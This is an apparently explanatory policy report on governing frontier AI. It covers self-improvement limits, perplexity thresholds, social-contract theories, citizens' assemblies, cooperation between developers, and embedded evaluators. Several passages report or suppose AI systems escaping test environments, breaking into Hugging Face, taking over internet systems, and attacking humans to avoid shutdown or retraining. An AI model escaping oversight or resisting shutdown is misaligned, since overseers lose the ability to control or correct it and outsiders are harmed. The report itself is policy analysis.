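Three of the five proposals would restrict or audit recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A law that used this definition would apply to no developer. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and a developer could avoid the definition indefinitely by having one employee approve the final design.

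A broad definition would cover everybody, because Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training program would count, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in February, opposed imposing standards then, largely because its author doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

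A rule could instead be based on how much of the research AI does. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first specifying the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A developer that passed that point would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads is one possible measure, but the company uses its own models to produce the ratings. Computing power is easier to audit. California would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which Sarma and colleagues say no developer reports systematically. A law might then limit the computing power that AI systems can use for experiments that no person has approved.

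Amodei's waiting period avoids much of the problem, because officials wouldn't have to decide whether a company had achieved recursive self-improvement. A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not work on improving future models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Even if training took no time, at most four generations a year could build on one another with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

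Disputes would then arise over other terms in the law. A developer could release many small improvements, each too minor to count as significantly more capable, so the law would have to cover their combined effect. If the law exempted safety research, as Anthropic's own rule does, a developer could claim that a technique that makes a model more obedient was a safety measure even if it also made the model more useful. These disputes are narrower than the argument over what recursive self-improvement means, and an inspector with access to the developer's records could resolve many of them.

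### Could OpenAI's measure carry legal weight?

OpenAI wants to base capability thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they have reached a concrete goal, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

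One clear advantage of perplexity over computing power as a trigger is that it reflects improvements from more efficient training methods. A developer can also measure perplexity throughout training and stop as it nears a limit.

But perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would also have encouraged developers to focus more on the kinds of training it didn't cover.

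The scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures its scores on its private code, and other developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief makes this objection in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, where Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A regulator could reduce some of these problems by testing every model on the same secret collection of text and measuring the score per character instead of per token. A model trained mostly on code would still be at an unfair disadvantage if the collection consisted of novels.

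Courts would expect a regulator to explain its choice of limit, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The lowest score a model could reach is also unknown, and near that floor a tiny improvement may represent a large gain in ability. An official could not easily defend 0.70 over 0.72 as the point where danger begins, but could more easily defend the number as a point where closer review begins, much as existing laws use 10²⁶ operations. Perplexity could therefore be useful as one of several triggers for review, along with computing power and direct tests of dangerous abilities. It could not be the standard for approval, because it measures how well a model predicts text and contains no information about whether people can control the model.

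## What is a social contract for AI?

A regulator that approves AI models has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and no test can settle that. Testers may find that agents escape once in 10,000 runs, but that doesn't show whether the people those agents might harm should have to bear the risk. One answer is that they should if they have accepted the terms, or would accept them under fair conditions. Philosophers call such terms a social contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the basic idea is that if everyone subject to enforced arrangements agrees to them, their agreement shows that the arrangements are legitimate, just or binding, though even this basic idea is controversial.

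*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares five versions of social contract theory and distinguishes three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is a deliberate agreement, such as a signature. Tacit consent is what people supposedly give by living in a country and using its roads. Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would give under impartial conditions. Chung and Schiff also distinguish three grounds for calling power legitimate: it follows established rules, it meets moral standards such as fairness, or the people under it accept its right to govern.

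They write mainly about governments that use AI to run welfare, policing and immigration. But the ideas of the five thinkers they discuss are also useful for thinking about who should control frontier AI, and those thinkers would want very different things.

### Five thinkers on frontier AI

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. He thought that people with no common power over them would live in a war of all against all, and that they would rationally give a sovereign almost unlimited power in return for safety. Without such a power, he wrote, agreements "are but words and of no strength". A Hobbesian would put little trust in developers' pledges and would want a state strong enough to shut down any model. Citizens would then have hardly any protection if the state used AI against them. But in Hobbes's theory people owe obedience only while the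 sovereign can protect them, so they would no longer have to obey a government that lost control of AI.

John Locke thought that people have natural rights to life, liberty and property, and that rulers hold power in trust to protect them. He held that laws must be general and known in advance, and that rulers may not govern by "extemporary decrees". He would probably have preferred an approval law with published criteria to the US government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Locke also believed that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its protection, because they are free to leave. This argument applies poorly to AI, since nobody can escape the effects of a frontier model by emigrating.

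Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people are free under a law only if they made it themselves. He rejected lawmaking by representatives, so he would have wanted California's citizens, not its legislature, to vote on SB 53. He also thought laws should express the "general will", the interest that citizens share. The danger in his theory is that anyone who claims to know the general will, including a company that says it is building AI for all humanity, can dismiss dissent.

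John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would allow inequality only where it helped the worst-off. If people didn't know whether they would be shareholders in an AI company or workers replaced by its models, they would accept the company's wealth only if the workers also benefited.

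Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defended a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. He would let developers spend their own money on training whatever they liked. But a break-in like the one at Hugging Face violates somebody's rights, so the state could make OpenAI pay. Chung and Schiff leave out Nozick's theory of risk, which holds that people may forbid an activity that is too likely to harm others, provided they compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. His example is forbidding an epileptic to drive. A libertarian could therefore accept a limit on frontier training, though perhaps at some expense to taxpayers.

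### Does AI fall short on every theory?

Chung and Schiff conclude that how governments now use AI falls short of all five theories. Their case is good for Locke, because when a person must go through an automated system to claim a benefit or file a tax return, her use of it is no evidence that she consents. It is also good for Rousseau, since citizens rarely help write the rules inside such systems. It is fairly good for Rawls, because people who don't know how a system treats different groups can't judge whether they would have agreed to it.

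The case is much weaker for Hobbes and Nozick. Chung and Schiff write that a Hobbesian government could justify predictive policing software by pointing to lower crime, even if the software targeted some communities unfairly. They also write that Nozick's theory accepts secrecy where nobody's rights are violated. The AI system passes the test in both examples, and they count this as a fault in the theory. They may be right, but the paper gives a follower of Nozick little reason to change his mind.

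Their remedy takes something from each thinker. Every public AI system should have a named authority with legal responsibility for it (Hobbes). Decisions that affect rights should be reversible (Locke), citizens should help design the rules (Rousseau), officials should test for unfair effects on different groups (Rawls), and people should have a practical alternative to dealing with the AI (Nozick). These are sensible rules for a welfare office. They owe less to Hobbes than the paper suggests, because his sovereign is accountable to no one. They also include no way to resolve conflicts between them. For example, a Rawlsian might tax AI profits to help the poor, whereas Nozick compared taxing people's earnings to forced labour. People would still have to choose between these views, presumably by voting.

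Chung and Schiff also want governments to measure regularly whether people think government use of AI is fair. Surveys could expose a system that people hate, but a popular policy can still be bad. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, was popular and probably did more harm than good.

### Putting society in the loop

Engineers often keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system, corrects its mistakes and is accountable for the harm it causes. This works when everybody wants the same thing, such as a plane that lands safely. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that such supervision is not enough for systems with broad effects, because the people they affect want different things. He proposes adding a social contract, in which the public would settle the trade-offs between values such as privacy and security and decide who gains and who loses. Someone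 would then check that the systems comply with the agreement.

Suppose the software for self-driving cars has two settings, and that 10 passengers and 30 pedestrians die each year with the first, while 15 passengers and 20 pedestrians die with the second. The second setting saves five lives a year, but car buyers prefer the first. A supervisor who checks only that the software works as designed will find nothing wrong with either. In Rahwan's scheme, the public, including pedestrians, would choose the setting, and inspectors would compare the actual deaths with what the public had accepted.

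Rahwan describes three obstacles. Lawyers and ethicists can't always express values in a form that engineers can build into a machine. Harm to outsiders is hard to measure, especially when it comes through a long chain of causes. And engineers can't always describe their systems' behavior clearly enough for others to check it, since even "fairness" has several mathematical definitions. To address the first obstacle, Rahwan and his colleagues built an online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Its respondents were internet volunteers, so they aren't a representative sample of pedestrians.

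With frontier models, the hardest part is checking that they meet the public's terms. A public could decide to tolerate at most a one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing control, but no inspector could tell whether a model met that limit. The timing of public consultation matters too. Rahwan notes that technology can change what a society finds acceptable, as smartphones did with privacy. If officials consult people only after their jobs and hospitals depend on AI, they may accept terms they would have refused five years earlier. This extends Collingridge's dilemma, because the delay changes people's standards as well as their options.

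Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argue in *The Social Contract for AI* that a social contract arises when there is enough consensus in society to adopt a technology. For AI, that takes a purpose society accepts, a safe and responsible method, a level of risk that society is aware of, and an outcome that benefits it. They don't ask for zero risk, because demanding it would stifle innovation. They warn that recklessly pushing unsafe or unethical AI could cause a backlash that takes decades to resolve, and that introducing AI by stealth, with little disclosure or public education, could cause social and political instability.

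OpenAI's July tests would have met only part of this checklist. Many people would accept the purpose of measuring how well models can attack computers, and the results could help defenders. But the method was unsafe, as the break-in showed. Hugging Face also didn't know the level of risk it bore, since nobody had told it that it was exposed.

The checklist is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose for society to accept. Snyder Caron and Gupta also don't specify how much consensus is enough. Widespread use doesn't establish consensus. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but someone who uses it to write a cover letter has not agreed to let OpenAI test a hacking prototype with its monitors off.

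### Asking people

Several researchers have tried to find out what people would agree to. The most direct test of Rawls's idea is *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. Across five studies, 2,508 people chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. Some members had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either raise the total harvest, mostly by helping those already well placed, or help the worst-off.

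Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics explained the choice well, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining it, so they weren't simply being cautious. They were also more likely to stick with their choice after they learned their own position and had a selfish reason to change it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that strangers can agree on terms, but the stakes were small and the participants were dividing up gains. They didn't have to weigh a faster cure against a chance of catastrophe without knowing whether they would be the patient.

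Anthropic's experiment of the same year, Collective Constitutional AI, came closer to a real model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to invite about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The final text left out statements that divided the participants, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences.

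Anthropic then trained a small model on the public's constitution and compared it with one trained on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. One small model is weak evidence for that claim. The method also leaves out the issues that divided people, so it avoids the hardest questions.

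The company hasn't repeated the exercise for its main models. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and from Claude itself. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to do with it. Far more people took part than in the 2023 experiment, but they were customers and had no vote.

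Other companies have similar records. In 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build ways of gathering public input. It did not have to act on the results, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says that nothing came of it on the scale OpenAI could support. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a Programmable Mutter blog post about the programme, argues that OpenAI sought input on questions it found awkward and avoided those central to its profits, such as who decides when to release a new version and who gets the money. In 2022, Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

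None of these exercises covered whether developers should go ahead at all, but the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults on that question in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a halt, so it had an interest in the result. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept good evidence of safety and control, and Amodei could probably agree with the second group.

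More recent figures are similar but less specific. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, and that one survey found more trust in independent experts than in either the federal government or the industry. A large majority therefore wants something done, but there is much less agreement on who should do it. These numbers don't establish a mandate for any particular pause, since hardly anyone who answered had to consider the downsides of a pause or how China might respond. They are stronger evidence against the claim that the public has already accepted the present pace of AI development.

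### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and national governments. Landemore wants ordinary people to consider the drawbacks before they decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The essay appeared in the magazine *Noema* on 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for developers to slow down together.

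The argument for a social contract comes from game theory. Developers say they can't slow down because of their competitors, and Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

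Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare 4. A hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. Modest trust is enough with one partner, but with nine partners who are each 90% likely to stay, the chance that all of them do is only 39%, so he leaves. Better information can solve this problem because the hunters want the same thing, and they would all stay if they could see that everybody else was staying. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators engaged by the developers and using the developers' own thresholds wouldn't reassure a rival government.

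This is a good argument if a shared slowdown is what each side wants most. But if racing while the rival has stopped is worth 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the rival has stopped makes racing more tempting. A government that expects AI to bring lasting military supremacy probably sees it that way, while one that expects to lose control of the winning system does not. An assembly might persuade some governments to take the second view, which could matter more than its role in confirming that rivals have stopped.

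Organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members by lot, pay them, cover costs such as childcare, and provide experts and facilitators, as Landemore explains in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*. A global assembly did this in 2021 with 100 people from around the world, who wrote a declaration on climate change and sustainability. If everyone on Earth had the same chance of selection, a 100-person assembly would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. That is fair, but the US government is unlikely to defer to an assembly that gives only four seats to the country with most of the leading AI developers.

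One hundred members are also too few for a close decision. If 55% of humanity would favour a slowdown after hearing the evidence, a random group of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for it almost one time in five. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below one in 1,000. These figures are correct only if everyone invited accepts, and in practice people interested in politics are more likely to accept. Members from authoritarian countries may also fear punishment for voting against their government's wishes.

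An August post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They don't need to diagnose technical incidents, and would be too slow to do so. For example, no assembly would have noticed OpenAI's escaped agents in time. It is less clear whether an assembly should set the pace of AI development, because the right pace depends on both how much risk people will accept and how much safer a delay would make them. Economists can't yet measure how much safety a delay would add, so the members would have to rely on experts who disagree, and whoever picked the experts would have considerable influence.

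Landemore's August essay gives the fullest account of what might give the decisions force. She proposes three stages: a quick consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, online discussions between people, and then local and national assemblies that feed into a global one, with the United Nations as a natural convener. The resulting constitution for AI would bind in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would invoke it, and those who broke it would lose their reputation. Those who refused to take part could also be excluded from joint safety research and favourable deals on chips.

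Landemore concedes that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day. A bigger problem is that she expects such a norm to take decades to gain influence, while leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The penalties also depend on the countries that make and sell the chips, so they would work best against countries that lag behind and worst against the United States.

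She admits a further weakness in her first stage. She reports that an investigation by *The Economist* found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Summaries written by those models could misrepresent what people told them.

The precedents for citizens' assemblies are discouraging where no government has promised to act. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) accepts that the 2021 assembly's declaration had no effect, and blames the politicians. Tech Policy Press's *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* reports that a permanent global assembly has existed since September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. None of those three countries is home to a leading frontier AI developer. By contrast, when an Irish assembly recommended ending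 the country's near-total ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and the voters' decision became law.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, makes a more modest American proposal that does include an enforcement mechanism. A randomly selected council of citizens would choose a small set of model constitutions, and only companies that adopted one could win federal contracts. This could change what a model refuses to do, but it would not affect how fast developers train new models, and a developer could ignore it by giving up government business.

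Some critics object to the method itself. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it", since she would replace elected politicians. Voters can remove a bad government but not a bad assembly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for paying more attention to lasting publics, which continue to shape what people do collectively long after an assembly disbands. Both objections are weaker against an assembly that advises elected governments than against one that replaces them, although an assembly that only advises is easier to ignore.

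### Can people consent if they cannot refuse?

Nobody has signed a social contract for AI, and most people never will. Nozick thought hypothetical consent could not replace actual consent, because people's willingness to agree to something under imagined conditions doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on them. For example, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because a reasonable patient would have agreed.

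Defenders of Rawls can answer that hypothetical consent tests whether terms are fair and isn't meant to replace actual consent. This seems right, but it means that while the test can show that a proposed rule is one-sided, it can't show that a company which meets the test has permission to expose people to danger.

Tacit consent is harder to defend. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea by imagining a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. Hume thought it absurd to say that the man accepts the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. People who dislike frontier AI are in much the same position. They can avoid chatbots, but not a cyberattack on their hospital or a labour market full of AI agents.

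Chung and Schiff accept that opting out is often impossible and suggest other safeguards, such as a chance to review and challenge new rules before they take effect. When everyone shares a risk, refusal is effective only if it is collective. A parliament can refuse on behalf of its citizens if it has the legal power to stop a model and enough information to know when to use that power. If a company consults the public about its chatbot's manners but decides on training alone, people can give their views but cannot refuse. Without binding rules, the public may have no way to withhold consent, which is the best reply to those who see public consent as a soft alternative to such rules.

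Foreigners have even less say. Californians wrote SB 53, but a model trained in California can harm people in Kenya who never had a vote there. The United Nations held the first round of a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to such talks. So far the dialogue has been used only to consult people, not to make decisions.

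Future people can't take part in any assembly, but one could include them by extending Rawls's veil of ignorance so that those behind it don't know when they will live. If 8 billion people are alive now and 100 billion more may follow, somebody behind this veil has only about a 7% chance of being alive today. She would care far more about human survival than about a two-year delay to a cure. Yet the choice also affects whether those 100 billion people will ever exist, and it is unclear whether people who may never exist can be parties to a contract. Wales has a more practical arrangement, a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them.

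### Contracts with the AI systems themselves

All of these contracts are between people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making contracts with AI systems too. They argue that AI systems that have their own goals and are capable enough to threaten people should have the right to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think these rights would make people safer, whether or not AI systems can feel anything.

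The argument for a social contract begins with a prisoner's dilemma. People have a reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI has a reason to disable them first. In a made-up example, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5, and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

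If the two sides can trade, and trade adds 3 to what each gets from peace, then peace is worth 6 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. This turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which neither side has a reason to attack if each expects the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts to a bare right not to be harmed because trade gives both sides something to lose. People who had only promised to leave an AI alone would still gain by breaking the promise.

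This arrangement is vulnerable because the payoffs will change. If the AI becomes powerful enough to gain 8 from an attack, it does better by attacking than by accepting the 6 it gets from peace, so the arrangement no longer restrains it. The arrangement is therefore most reliable while the AI is weak, which is when people need it least.

Supporters can appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. The AI gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, but the person gives up only one, so the AI gains by trading reports for the person's repairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, objected in a 2024 essay that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once engines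 replaced them. The principle shows that two parties can gain from trade, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. An AI might do better by taking the land and energy that keep people alive and using them to run more copies of itself.

It is also unclear who would sign the contract. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the same model. If one copy broke it, a court would have to decide whether to punish that copy, every copy, or the next version, which might have different goals.

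The hardest conflict is between the contract and human control of the AI. If a developer can delete an AI before paying it, the contract gives the AI no reason to cooperate. A court could forbid the deletion, but people would then lose some of their power to stop the system. Salib and Goldstein's bargain might still be worth making with an AI that people could no longer stop anyway, but it would be a poor one to offer while they still can.

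## Can developers and governments hold one another to limits by agreement?

Anyone who wants to slow frontier AI by agreement has to get rivals to sign. OpenAI wants common standards, Amodei wants developers to slow down together, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. All of them might gain if everyone held back, but any that did so alone could lose badly.

### When do rivals cooperate?

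Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out when it is rational for a developer to be careful. Let *a* be its payoff if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, the developer should be careful too when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

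Developers are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (*p* is high), both gain from shared caution (*a* is high), each loses little if it is cautious and its rival isn't (*b* is not too low), each gains little by exploiting a careful rival (*c* is low), and a race without precautions would hurt them both (*d* is low).

If *a* is 6, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 3, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference. With a fine of 5 and an inspector who catches 40% of offenders, the average penalty is 2, which is still too small to change anyone's decision. At 50%, being careful is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to be careful. At 60%, it is the better choice however little the developer trusts its rival. A modest improvement in inspection can therefore decide whether an agreement holds.

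Inspection can help even without a fine if it catches cheating quickly. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the race, and a careful developer drops its precautions as soon as it learns that its rival has dropped its own. If discovery takes half the race, the cheat gets 5.5 and the victim 1.5, and a developer must be more than 75% confident that its rival will be careful before caution is the better choice. If discovery takes a quarter of the race, that threshold falls to 30%.

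Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that customers, courts and regulators already change these payoffs in other industries. Fines and lawsuits make cutting corners less profitable, and customers who pay more for safe products reward careful companies. They also compare two industries that tried to police themselves. The American nuclear industry's inspection body generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

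Agreements also hold better when the same companies deal with one another repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very fast, developers' dealings may be closer to a one-time interaction. Vague agreements are also a problem, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken them.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

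In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated images and sound. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. For example, to earn the point for empowering its safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

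The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%, according to the paper's abstract. (Its results section gives 22.9%, but the average can't exceed 21% if 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.)

These figures are not rates of compliance, because the companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company that protects its weights well has good reason to keep the details private. Other scores are too high. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that make no images or sound got the points automatically. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

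The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the others, but the members may have been more careful from the start. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a reason to do this without the pledges because it is good advertising.

Wang and colleagues found that nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. They recommend that future pledges be precise, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results. There seems to have been no later audit, so it is unclear whether companies have kept the 2023 pledges any better since.

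### From a petition to a White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The idea spread after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, said that developers must coordinate to slow down, and compared the explosive growth he expected in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The petition bound nobody, because employees can't commit their employers, but it showed executives that some of their staff would welcome restraint. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

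On 12 September Amodei borrowed the petition's phrase. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

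Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which does not require it to slow down. He gave no figure for the limits in the second.

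Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping capabilities from the public is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had never released.

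Others objected to who was setting the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. His objection is a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set the limits, though it doesn't show that the plan is bad.

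On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The most specific promise is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

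Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to Nautilus, critics complain that it leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined, sets no consequences for a breach, and doesn't mention pacing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

The Accord repeats most of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledges. Its terms are vague, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The external auditor is an improvement, but the published terms don't require its findings to be shared outside the company. In the worked example, this is like an inspection that carries no fine and whose results the rival never sees, so it changes neither company's incentives much.

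The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. On 4 October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

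In early October, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an odd choice because it has run a joint business group with the consulting firm since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators said that nobody should assess a developer from the inside while doing other major business with it. Accenture's engineers may do honest work, but if the firm embarrasses Anthropic, it could lose their joint business as well as the assessment fee.

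The later arrangement with METR is much better. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

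OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitors would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

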